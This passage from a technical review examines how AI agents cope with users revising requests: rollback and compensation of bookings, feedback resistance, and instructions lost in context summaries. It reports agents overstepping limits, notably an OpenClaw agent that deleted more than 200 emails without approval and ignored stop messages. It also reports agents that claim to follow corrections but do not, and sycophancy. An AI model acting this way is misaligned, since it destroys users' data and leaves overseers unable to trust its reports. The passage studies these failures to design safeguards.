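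To test whether conversation length alone could cause this drop, the researchers gave a model the full request at the start, then added as many turns in which nothing changed. The model's average score was 0.734, close to its single-turn score of 0.778 and well above the 0.469 it scored in conversations with changes. Length therefore explains little of the loss. However, the control removes both outdated instructions and the delivery of the task in pieces, so it can't separate their effects.

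The *DynaRev* comparison suggests that receiving a task in pieces isn't very harmful when no earlier instructions have to be dropped. If that also holds for the tasks in IntentFlux, most of the loss there comes from old instructions that still influence the answer. InterruptBench doesn't fully fit this explanation, since its agents handled a single revision about as well as a single addition. Perhaps agents can manage one outdated detail but not several.

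In all these tests, the timing of the user's changes is fixed in advance. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) reports that this is true across the field, where changes mostly follow a schedule or depend on the outcome of an earlier step. Real users tend to speak up when they see something wrong. Their corrections may be easier to follow because they can point to the mistake, or harder because the agent has by then built more work on it.

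### Restating the whole request

If old and new instructions interfere with each other, a harness could replace them with one up-to-date request. *DynaRev* tests this with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each time the user changed something, the researchers either left the instructions as they were or rewrote them as a single request. They also varied whether the agent kept its history and whether it kept its place in the browser.

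| What happens at each change | Requirements met | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continues with the new message added | 64.7% | 50.3 |
| The agent continues with one rewritten request | 71.8% | 44.9 |
| History cleared, browser kept | 64.8% | 53.6 |
| History cleared, browser kept, request rewritten | 66.3% | 52.8 |
| History cleared and browser restarted | 58.6% | 59.7 |
| History cleared, browser restarted, request rewritten | 52.5% | 61.5 |

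Rewriting the request worked best when the agent kept everything else. It then met more requirements in fewer steps. Restarting the browser worsened the results, partly because the agent had to repeat its work within the same limit of 100 steps. For the dinner, the best approach would be to send the agent one complete request that includes the vegetarian menu, while leaving the caterer's page open and the hotel booking in its history. The experiment covers only one model, and a harness that rewrites requests can make mistakes, as CohortFlow sometimes did with ambiguous corrections.

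IntentFlux takes a similar approach with StateForge, a system that uses a second model to keep a list of the requirements that still apply. When the user replaces a requirement, StateForge also removes any conclusions that depended on the old one. This raised the average score of Qwen3.5-122B from 0.367 to 0.467. Two tools that only shortened the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, presumably because a summary can keep an outdated instruction along with its replacement.

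When the researchers supplied a perfect list of what the user wanted, the score rose to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 for a direct request. The old conversation remained in the context, so even a perfect list may not be enough while the model can still read the outdated instructions. The list format may not be essential, since two simpler recaps that used about as much computation did not score significantly differently from StateForge.

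Training can make a model somewhat better at adapting when a request changes. Researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on examples in which a teacher model explicitly updated the requirements as it reasoned. The trained model's score on requests that changed rose from 0.296 to 0.461, while its score on direct requests fell from 0.745 to 0.718.

Users can also restate the request themselves. In another test, an agent used live tools to handle jobs such as deliveries and travel bookings. Changing the request during the conversation lowered the agent's score for partly completed work by 0.103, though it fully completed as many tasks as it did without changes. The gap disappeared when the simulated user repeated the whole final request near the end. An organiser who has changed the date, the menu and the guest list could likewise repeat the full request before the agent books anything.

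## Repairing work that was done before the correction

After a request is restated, the agent knows what to do next, but its earlier actions, such as an order placed with a caterer, still stand. The agent also has to find the actions that conflict with the new request and reverse them where it can, without losing too much good work. *Revisable by Design*, by Zhai and colleagues, presents a theory of this kind of repair and an algorithm tested on a benchmark called StreamBench.

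### What an agent can undo

Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into what it believes and what it has changed in the world. Its beliefs are the text in its context, so the harness can always restore an earlier version by deleting everything after a given step. Changes in the world are harder to reverse. If the harness deletes a hotel booking confirmation from the context, the agent loses its record of a booking that is still in effect.

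They sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world.

| Class | Meaning | Example | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing | Searching for caterers | Nothing to reverse |
| Reversible | Another action cancels it exactly | Creating a file | Delete the file |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leaves an acceptable result | Emailing the guests | Send a correction |
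| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | A payment that has settled | Impossible |

"Read-only" would be a clearer name for the first class than "idempotent". Programmers normally call an action idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once, and that includes actions that change something, such as setting the menu to vegetarian.

It can also be hard to decide which class an action belongs to. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring something exactly: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever does the repair must already have permission to put it back, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. They therefore treat a message to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it, whereas Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable. Both are reasonable, because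 the class depends on what the email said. If the agent emailed guests the wrong menu, a correction works well enough, but it wouldn't help if the agent had emailed them a list of everyone's salaries. This means the email tool can't be given a single label that covers every email it sends.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, using their own five classes for how hard an action is to undo. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft. In 67 cases he rated the action as harder to undo than the draft had.

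A reversible action may not stay reversible after other people make changes. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Similarly, if the organiser has added the guests' allergies to a document the agent created, deleting the document no longer undoes only the agent's work.

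### The cost of changing course

The idea of compensation comes from databases. A long-running database transaction can delay shorter ones that need the same data. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting the long transaction into a series of smaller ones, called a saga. The database guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

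Zhai and colleagues credit this work and apply it to an agent whose user has changed the request. They define the cost of adapting as

$$\mathrm{AdaptCost} = C_{\mathrm{comp}} + C_{\mathrm{waste}}$$

C_comp is the cost of undoing or compensating for earlier actions, and C_waste is the value of the finished work that the agent discards. The formula leaves out the cost of the new work, such as the higher price if the only vegetarian caterer in town charges twice as much.

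The paper's central claim is that an agent can be only as flexible as its actions are reversible. A conflicting action that changed nothing needs no repair. A reversible one has to be undone, which usually takes little work. Once the agent has taken a conflicting compensable action, no algorithm can avoid the work of compensating for it, and after a conflicting irreversible action the agent can't fully satisfy the new request. All this follows directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice because even a better model can't unsend an email. Developers who want corrections to require less repair have to change the tools or the order in which the agent uses them.

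Zhai and colleagues also propose a "reversibility ratio", the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible. They claim that if the ratio is ρ, a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. This doesn't follow, because the ratio is based on which tools are available, not how often the agent uses them, and because a hotel booking that still suits the organiser costs nothing to keep.

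### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

Their algorithm, the Revision Absorber, starts when the user sends a change. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
absorb(actions, request, change):
    new_request = request + change

    start = none
    for action in actions, oldest first:
        if action is compensable or irreversible:
            if action conflicts with new_request:
                start = action
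                stop scanning

    if start exists:
        for action from start to the latest:
            reversible:    run its inverse
            compensable:   run its compensation
            irreversible:  run a fallback
        cut the context back to just before start

    plan the remaining work for new_request
```

The first line adds the change to the request. The scan then goes through the agent's actions, starting with the oldest, and uses a language model to check whether each compensable or irreversible one still fits the updated request. It stops at the first conflict, so it needs at most one model call per such action.

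If the scan finds an action that conflicts with the new request, the next loop undoes that action and everything after it, including later actions that don't conflict. Idempotent actions need no undoing. If an action is irreversible, a sensible fallback would be to tell the user which part of the request the agent can no longer meet. The harness then removes the corresponding steps from the context, and the agent plans the rest of the task from the repaired state. If the scan finds no conflict, the agent keeps everything and continues with the new request.

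The undo loop is flawed because it runs from the oldest action to the newest. If an agent creates a folder and then puts a file in it, trying to delete the folder first may fail because the folder isn't empty. Reverse order is safer. *POLAR* (2026) notes that an earlier system for agents, *SagaLLM* (2025), runs its compensating actions that way.

### The dinner in eight steps

Suppose the dinner agent has completed eight steps when the organiser asks for a vegetarian menu. In this version, the caterer can't cook one, so the agent has to cancel the booking. The email to the guests gave the date and place but didn't mention the menu. The costs are in arbitrary units, and undoing a reversible step has a cost of zero.

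| Step | Action | Class | Cost to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search venues | Idempotent | 0 |
| 2 | Create a planning document | Reversible | 0 |
| 3 | Book the hotel | Compensable | 40 (cancellation fee) |
| 4 | Search caterers | Idempotent | 0 |
| 5 | Book the caterer | Compensable | 60 (cancellation fee) |
| 6 | Email the guests | Compensable | 10 (sending a correction) |
| 7 | Draft the agenda | Reversible | 0 |
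| 8 | Search trains | Idempotent | 0 |

The agent could restart, roll back to the earliest conflict, or repair only what the change affects.

| Response | Steps it undoes or discards | Compensation | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restart | 1 to 8 | 110 | 8 |
| Rollback from step five | 5 to 8 | 70 | 4 |
| Selective repair | 5 | 60 | 1 |

If each lost step counts as one unit, the totals are 118, 74 and 61. Most of the benefit of rollback comes from saving the hotel. But it also means telling the guests to disregard a correct email, deleting a good agenda and discarding the train times, all of which the agent then has to redo.

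Zhai and colleagues prove that rolling back to just before the earliest conflict is optimal. A shorter rollback would leave the beef booking in place, while a longer one would undo and discard more. They assume that the costs of undoing and discarding never fall as the rollback gets longer, but acknowledge that bulk discounts are an exception. If one company ran both the hotel and the catering and charged 50 to cancel everything, rolling back from step three would cost 60 in compensation, less than the 70 for rolling back from step five.

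The theorem compares only rollbacks, in which the agent keeps everything up to some step and gives up the rest. It doesn't cover selective repair, so it doesn't contradict the table, where selective repair does better than rollback. If the email had mentioned beef, selective repair would also have to correct the email. The compensation would then be 70, the same as for rollback, but the agent would lose two steps instead of four.

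The scan also skips conflicting reversible actions. Suppose the planning document from step two lists beef as the main course. The scan skips it because the agent can still edit or delete the document, and the rollback starts at step five. The document keeps the wrong menu unless the agent happens to correct it later. Zhai and colleagues assume that reversible actions don't affect whether earlier work fits the new request, which is false here.

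Adding reversible actions to the scan would create a worse problem. The earliest conflict would be step two, so the agent would cancel the hotel and pay 110 in compensation because of one word in a document. With selective repair, it could change the word and pay 60 to cancel the caterer.

### Repairing only what the change affects

Selective repair needs a record of dependencies like the ones in *BoardroomAI* and *CohortFlow*. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps one for agent workflows in general, recording which pieces of information each step reads. When the user changes a piece of information, the software finds the steps that read it and the steps that used their results.

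The software then stops affected work that is running, holds back affected work that hasn't started and reruns what the new request still needs. Everything else continues. Before any result or outside action takes effect, the software checks again that no later change has made it obsolete. If the record is incomplete, the software reruns more of the work, up to a full restart.

Using Qwen3-14B, Qi and colleagues compared selective repair with rolling back to the earliest conflict. Selective repair needed 43.6% fewer model calls in one application and 31.3% fewer in another. Compared with a full restart, it needed 56.0% and 40.6% fewer. In all 15,939 test runs, the final result matched what a restart would have produced.

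The time savings were much smaller. In the application with the larger reduction in calls, the median run finished only 5.9% sooner than with rollback, because the avoided work would often have run in parallel with work the agent had to do anyway. A test based on real code repositories showed no clear difference in finishing time.

How often selective repair would help depends on the changes people make. Qi and colleagues examined 30 messages from *SWE-chat* that users had sent while an agent was working, and judged 20 to be real revisions. In ten of these, the agent mainly needed to redo everything after a certain point, so rollback would work about as well as selective repair. Six seemed to leave a separate branch of work intact. The researchers chose the sample for variety, so these proportions may not be typical, but they suggest that rollback is often good enough.

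*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows why an agent can't decide which finished work to keep by looking at each step separately. Suppose it has filtered a list of hotels by location and then by rating, and the user asks for somewhere near the airport instead. The rating requirement hasn't changed, but the rating filter was applied to hotels in the wrong place, so its result is useless. A rule that checks only the rating requirement can't distinguish this from a case where the input is still good, and Chowdhury proves that any fixed rule of this kind will sometimes keep a bad result or discard a good one.

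His solution is to ask the model only what kind of change the user has made, and let ordinary code trace the consequences through the record. On travel-planning tasks, GPT-4o achieved 44% of the possible savings when it judged each step individually and 90% when it classified the change once. With perfect classification, repair cost 43% less than restarting.

Rollback doesn't need this record. A step can depend only on earlier steps, so undoing everything after the first conflict also removes whatever depended on it. The agent still has to find that conflict, but it won't leave dependent steps behind. Selective repair can miss a dependent step if the dependency wasn't recorded. For example, if the agenda reserved an hour for the cancelled caterer to set up, and the record doesn't link that hour to the caterer, the agenda will keep the wrong time. Manivannan's method for tracing affected conclusions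 often missed some when just a tenth of the links were absent.

Even a complete record doesn't settle what a good repair should leave behind. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, call a repair sound if the result is the same as if the cancelled action had never happened and only the other actions had run. They give an example in which this is too strict. One customer reserves the last five seats on a flight, so the airline turns away another who wants three. The first customer then cancels. This frees the seats but doesn't bring back the second customer, so the repair isn't sound by their definition, though most airlines would accept it.

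An agent may have to accept the same kind of leftover. If it turned down a cheaper hotel because the beef caterer didn't deliver there, cancelling the caterer doesn't make the hotel booking wrong, but the organiser might now prefer the cheaper hotel. The agent should tell the organiser about that option instead of silently keeping or cancelling the booking.

Chowdhury's method doesn't cover actions whose side effects remain after the agent discards their results. Qi and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by holding back outside actions, and they don't measure the cost of compensating for bookings already made. To repair only the affected parts of the dinner, an agent would need both Qi and colleagues' record of dependencies and Zhai and colleagues' classes, which indicate how to reverse each step.

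### StreamBench

Zhai and colleagues tested their algorithm on three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model. The main experiment had 1,008 runs, divided equally among seven ways of responding to a change. A separate instance of a DeepSeek model scored the results from 1 to 5 by comparing the revised request with what the agent reported and did.

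The table shows averages for five of the seven methods. A step counts as wasted if the agent completed it before the change and discarded it afterwards.

| Response to the change | Quality | Wasted steps | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information at the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Rollback algorithm | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Continue with the change added | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
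| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |

The algorithm did about as well as restarting and wasted far fewer steps, but it used 17% more tokens. This is probably because it keeps most of the earlier conversation, which the model has to read again at every step. Simply continuing also keeps most of the conversation, and it used just as many tokens without the extra model calls for checking conflicts.

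The low waste results largely from the test's design. The change arrives immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and always contradicts it. The earliest conflicting action is therefore also the most recent one, and the algorithm has only one step to undo. In the dinner example, the vegetarian message would arrive just after the agent booked the caterer. Rollback and selective repair would then be identical, so StreamBench can't measure how much good work rollback loses when the correction comes later.

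Zhai and colleagues varied the timing in a separate simulation, using a scripted program instead of a real model. When the change came after all the compensable and irreversible actions, rollback wasted 2.10 steps and restarting wasted 7.67.

It is less clear that rollback improves the result. Its advantage over continuing came mostly from changes that narrowed the request, such as a new budget limit, where rollback scored 2.72 and continuing scored 1.92. When the user only added to the request, continuing did slightly better (3.63 against 3.60), which makes sense if most of the earlier work still fits.

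The algorithm's advantage looks even more doubtful when the runs are grouped by reversibility ratio. It beat continuing at only one of four levels, tied at two and lost at one. One tie was inevitable because the agent had no compensable or irreversible tools at that level, so the scan had nothing to find. These figures also conflict with the overall result. Continuing scored 2.78 at its worst level and between 2.92 and 3.70 at the others, so its overall average should be above 2.78. Either at least one of the tables is wrong or they describe different runs.

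The result also didn't carry over well to Claude Haiku 4.5. In 60 runs per method, the algorithm scored 2.07, compared with 2.48 for restarting and 2.08 for ignoring the change. Zhai and colleagues say that rollback helps only if the agent can make a coherent new plan afterwards. That's plausible, but Haiku scored 3.74 when it had the full request from the start, so the tasks themselves weren't beyond it.

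All the tools were simulated, so no caterer could refuse a cancellation or take a day to reply. The judge was also from the same model family as the agent. The experiment shows that rollback can save work when an agent notices a conflict early, but not that it produces better results than telling the agent about the change and letting it continue.

### What to remember after a rollback

Cutting the context back removes useful information along with the outdated plan. After a rollback from step five, the dinner agent's context ends with its search for caterers. It contains no record that the agent booked one, cancelled, and spent 60 of the organiser's budget on the fee. The algorithm gives the planner the current state of the world, but someone has to make sure that state includes the fee.

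Two other systems retain information when they roll back. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent returns to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together and adds information from previous attempts.

Keeping the whole history doesn't always help either. In 120 runs with GPT-5, Chowdhury found that agents passed 11% of the time when they kept their finished work and all their earlier messages, no better than after a restart. Replacing the messages with a short account of what was done and what remained raised the pass rate to 52%. This seems to conflict with *DynaRev*, where agents did best when they kept their history and received one rewritten request. The account may explain the difference, since an agent loses less when its history is cleared if it still knows what it has done. For the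 dinner, such an account should list the hotel booking, the cancelled caterer and the money left.

### Making repairs cheaper

An agent can avoid some repairs by delaying actions that are hard to undo. In the dinner example, it could search for trains and draft the agenda before booking anything, which would give the organiser more time to object before there was a fee to pay. *Atomix* (2026) builds a delay into the software around the tools. It groups related actions and makes them final only when no earlier work that affects them can still arrive.

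Waiting is risky too, because hotel rooms sell out. The agent can often reduce the risk of acting now by choosing a refundable rate or asking the hotel to hold the rooms until Friday. A booking that would otherwise cost 40 to cancel costs nothing to cancel during a free cancellation period.

Tools that change something should come with an undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Without one, the model has to guess how to reverse an action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a model may invent the wrong cancellation call or give it the wrong details. A developer can prevent this by specifying the matching cancellation for each booking tool and having the harness save the reference when the agent books. The reference should be stored outside the context, so that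 rolling back the context can't delete it.

Developers also need to test the undo. Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented way of undoing a commit in Git, a system that records versions of code. It normally worked, but when the commit had completed a merge of two versions, the undo lost Git's record that a merge had been in progress.

The undo can also fail partway. If the agent asks to cancel the caterer and the connection drops, it can't tell whether the cancellation went through. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making each undo step idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once, so the agent can safely send it again.

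In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) show that retrying without this protection can repeat a completed action. They tested two small Llama models on jobs such as renewing subscriptions and transferring money, and deliberately lost the confirmation of an action that had succeeded. The agents completed 83.54% of tasks under normal conditions, but on the same tasks they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.72% of the time. In 53.33% of trials where the software simply retried after an error, it repeated a completed action.

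A common protection is an idempotency key, an ID sent with each request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. In the three test jobs where the service supported keys, the agents always recovered and never duplicated an action. Where the service ignored the key, sending one made no difference. The tests covered broken connections rather than users changing their minds, but an agent that cancels one caterer and pays another also risks repeating an action.

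## Why corrections are acknowledged but not followed, or are later lost

An agent that can cancel a booking safely may still fail to do so when a user's correction requires it. Suppose the organiser writes, "The harvest menu isn't vegetarian. The soup has beef stock." The agent might go on treating the harvest menu as vegetarian. It might reply "Thanks, I'll change it" and then pay for the harvest menu. Or it might order a different menu but switch back two hours later while adding a late guest.

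The organiser gets beef stock in the soup each time, but the remedies differ. A fuller explanation might persuade an agent that hasn't accepted the correction, but it won't help one that accepted the correction and then lost it.

### When the model doesn't change its answer

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use criticism that is nearly always right. When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again with its earlier attempts and the feedback in its context, for up to ten rounds. The study tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, on nine tasks ranging from trivia to competition mathematics.

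Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback correctly. On AIME problems, even the best models finished 15% to 25% short of that level. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

Explanations did help. When given them, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems, 26.7 percentage points more than when the feedback was only "The answer is wrong!" Users can therefore expect better results if they explain what is wrong instead of just rejecting the work.

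Another model classified the problems that Claude still had wrong after ten rounds. On the four tasks analysed, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that Claude failed to use clear and accurate feedback. Despite the name, the experiment can't show that Claude refused the feedback, because a model can accept that its multiplication is wrong and then multiply wrongly again. No model scored above 20% on an artificial task that applied the rules of hexadecimal multiplication to ordinary numbers, which looks more like a lack of skill than a refusal.

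Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause and ruled out most candidates. Neither the model's confidence, its likely familiarity with the subject nor the number of reasoning steps predicted which errors would persist, and different models repeatedly failed on different questions. Having the model generate 25 answers and discarding those it had already tried raised scores, but not to the target.

Feedback can still improve a model's revisions. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without a user's feedback. On its more natural examples, feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

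One reason for the remaining failures may be that a model can see its own earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it the answer and accuracy of another model, which they had invented so that they could set both. Sometimes Gemma could see its first answer, and sometimes the researchers replaced it with "xx".

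| | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Changed its answer, advice disagreed | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Changed the answer, which the prompt attributed to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

The last row comes from a follow-up experiment, in which Gemma stuck to a visible answer only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when their first answers were visible.

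Agents nearly always work with their earlier answers visible, because their context is full of their own plans and actions. A harness could present disputed work as someone else's draft. As far as we know, no one has tested this on long tasks, and it could cause new problems, since an agent that has to repair its bookings needs an accurate record of who made them.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma changed its answer less often when it was more confident. This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Kumaran and colleagues used the probability of one option, while Jiang and colleagues averaged confidence over every token of a long solution. That average could easily be high even when confidence is low at the one step that matters.

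### When the reply changes but the work doesn't

A model's reply to the user and its tool calls are separate outputs, so the model can write "I'll switch to the vegetarian menu" and then submit the old order. A basic agent loop has no step that compares the reply with the tool call. The agent that accepted a new starting point on the map and then reported times for the old route failed this way.

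*The Compliance Gap* (2026) examines instructions about how to do a task, which AI systems say they will follow but often don't. Compliance was 97% on audit tasks, 4% on privacy tasks and 0% on file tasks. The paper explains the spread with a result from economics, that a worker with several duties concentrates on the ones whose results someone can measure. This explanation fits the numbers, but three kinds of task are too few to test it. The paper's more useful point in practice is that agents can write identical reports whether or not they followed the instruction, so nobody can measure compliance by reading them.

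An agent's final work can still violate a correction that software has stored, retrieved at the right time and shown to the agent. *TellOnce* (2026) calls this the "access–compliance gap". It draws on real coding-agent histories, pairing 142 user corrections with later behaviour that violated them. To address the gap, *TellOnce* turns preferences into rules that specify when they apply and how to check them. For the dinner, such a rule might be "Before paying any caterer, confirm that every dish on the order is vegetarian." The harness can then check the order instead of asking the agent whether it complied.

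*AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents' behaviour, separates what an agent does after a correction from what it claims. It has four categories for rechecking:

- The agent uses a tool, for example to run a search or a calculation.
- The agent makes a fresh comparison or count without a tool.
- The agent claims to have rechecked but shows no check.
- The agent neither shows nor claims a check.

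*AgentHabit* rates the wording of the agent's admission separately, which is sensible because "You're right, I made a mistake" is compatible with all four. When the organiser mentions the beef stock, the agent should open the caterer's ingredient list, and a developer can confirm from the log that it did.

Even a correct action right after the message doesn't mean that the correction will last, as the *DynaRev* results showed.

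### When the old instruction comes back

An agent can return to a replaced instruction because the old text is usually still in its context. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tests this by giving models short passages such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and measuring how likely they are to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on" with each day. In eight of nine models, the odds in favour of the overridden day were about 1.8 to 10 times higher than in a control (0.6 to 2.3 nats, a logarithmic unit). The correct day can still be the more likely continuation, but by a smaller margin.

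The researchers also blocked parts of the models' attention, the mechanism by which they draw on earlier text. In six models, hiding the old statement from the answer alone made no difference, because the models' internal representations of later text, including the correction, already contained the old value. Hiding the statement from everything that followed removed the old value's influence on the answer. This may help explain why agents in *DynaRev* did better when one rewritten request replaced the old instructions, since a correction that says "not Thursday" keeps Thursday in the text.

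Repeated changes make the problem worse. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested models with prompts that repeatedly assigned new values to a variable, then asked for the current one. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of that variable. GPT-4o and models of about 70 billion parameters still made mistakes after 64 changes, but they answered every prompt of matching length correctly when it contained no changes. With 256 changes, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. Few users correct an agent 256 times, so newer models should cope with simple replacements, but they still made this error when the pattern of updates was more complicated.

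A long context can also weaken an instruction that nothing has replaced. Attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one, so every new tool result competes with the organiser's message. As a simplified example, suppose the message has n tokens, the rest of the context has m, and the model scores each token of the message z points higher than the others. The message's share of attention is then

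$$\frac{n e^{z}}{n e^{z} + m}$$

With n = 10 and z = 5, a message gets about 60% of the attention among 1,000 tokens of other text, but only about 1.5% among 100,000. Real models have many attention heads and can give an important sentence a much higher score, so a long context doesn't always have this effect.

*Governance Decay* (2026) cites work by Gamage in which prohibitions weakened as a conversation went on, which Gamage attributes to this kind of dilution. The IntentFlux experiments suggested, however, that length may matter less than outdated text. *Governance Decay* also distinguishes dilution from deletion. A diluted instruction is still in the context, so the model may still act on it. Deletion happens when the harness summarises a full context and omits the instruction, which leaves the model unable to act on it.

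### What summaries leave out

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what summaries omit when coding agents work for hours. In one of their benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program from scratch under three rules, which appear only in the first message: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary omitted about one rule on average, and by the tenth about two were missing.

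Ordinary task scores would not show this. For the two models with million-token contexts, summarising earlier, and therefore more often, made no measurable difference to task performance. The agent can look up its progress in the files it has written, but the rules exist only in the conversation. In real sessions from *SWE-chat*, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

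So in the dinner example, some corrections are less likely to be lost than others. Once the agent has changed the caterer's order, the order itself shows that the menu is vegetarian, but an instruction like "Don't pay anyone until I've seen the invoice" leaves no such record.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such instructions side constraints. They inserted one into a history of about 100,000 tokens, had software condense the history, and checked whether the constraint survived. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. For GPT-5.4-mini, which they tested on longer histories, the survival rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material.

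Many of the histories were unrelated conversations joined together, which probably makes a single early sentence easier to lose. The researchers therefore also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, using the records of agents that worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

More constraints survived when histories were shorter. At 10,000 tokens, about 90% survived in one of the three settings. But summarising sooner won't solve the problem alone, because the harness would then have to summarise more often, and Salle and colleagues found that losses grow with every summary.

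### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X about an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source system for running personal agents. According to TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026), she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her real one.

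Yue used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it carried on. Her post, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, describes running to the computer that hosted the agent. She stopped it by killing its processes. When she confronted it afterwards, the agent replied, "I violated it. You're right to be upset," and promised not to do it again. Unless the software saved that promise somewhere permanent, a later summary could drop it too.

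Yue believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises TechCrunch's report. She wasn't certain of the whole explanation, and wrote in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had already deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed something.

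Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but it doesn't explain well why it didn't stop. Her stop messages were new, so an earlier summary can't have removed them. They may have been queued until a safe point, or the model may have read them and continued. It's unclear from the public accounts which happened. A stop enforced by the harness would have worked in either case.

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. Their agent, running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, had to suggest deletions under the same kind of restriction. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. The agent never deleted anything without approval before the summary, but it did so afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions.

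The restriction remained in the summary in only 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the restriction was missing. Losing the instruction made a violation much more likely, but most agents that lost it still deleted nothing. The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the "continue" message, so they weren't fully independent trials.

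### Keeping instructions outside the summary

The simplest remedy is for the user to repeat the instruction. When Wang and colleagues restated the restriction in the first message after the summary, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13 out of 100. That is still far too many when the agent is deleting someone's email, and the remedy depends on the user noticing that the harness has summarised the context.

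A harness can instead keep constraints in a separate list and attach the list to every summary. Wang and colleagues' version retained more than 90% of the constraints in all three main settings. Just telling the summariser to look out for constraints worked less well. In the hardest setting, which used long chat histories, the instruction preserved fewer than 40% of them, compared with 90.3% for the separate list.

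Saving the entire conversation to a file loses nothing, but Salle and colleagues found no gain in task scores when they tried it. They didn't measure whether agents followed rules. Such a file might not help an agent follow a rule, though, because an agent that no longer has the rule in its context has little reason to search for it.

The harness also has to update the list when the user revises or withdraws a constraint, or the agent will keep enforcing a restriction the user no longer wants.

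With the separate list, models chose the compliant answer to a two-option question 93.4% to 96.3% of the time. This result should be read cautiously, because in the inbox experiment the agent sometimes deleted emails even when the restriction was in its context. For actions that are hard to undo, the harness should block the tool until the user approves, regardless of what the summary contains.

### Giving way to a mistaken user

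All these remedies make agents more responsive, which is a problem when the user is wrong. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to yield to a user's unsupported opinion. A later section covers how training can cause it.

The same Gemma model that clung to its visible answers also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks a. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in b should fall to

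$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63$$

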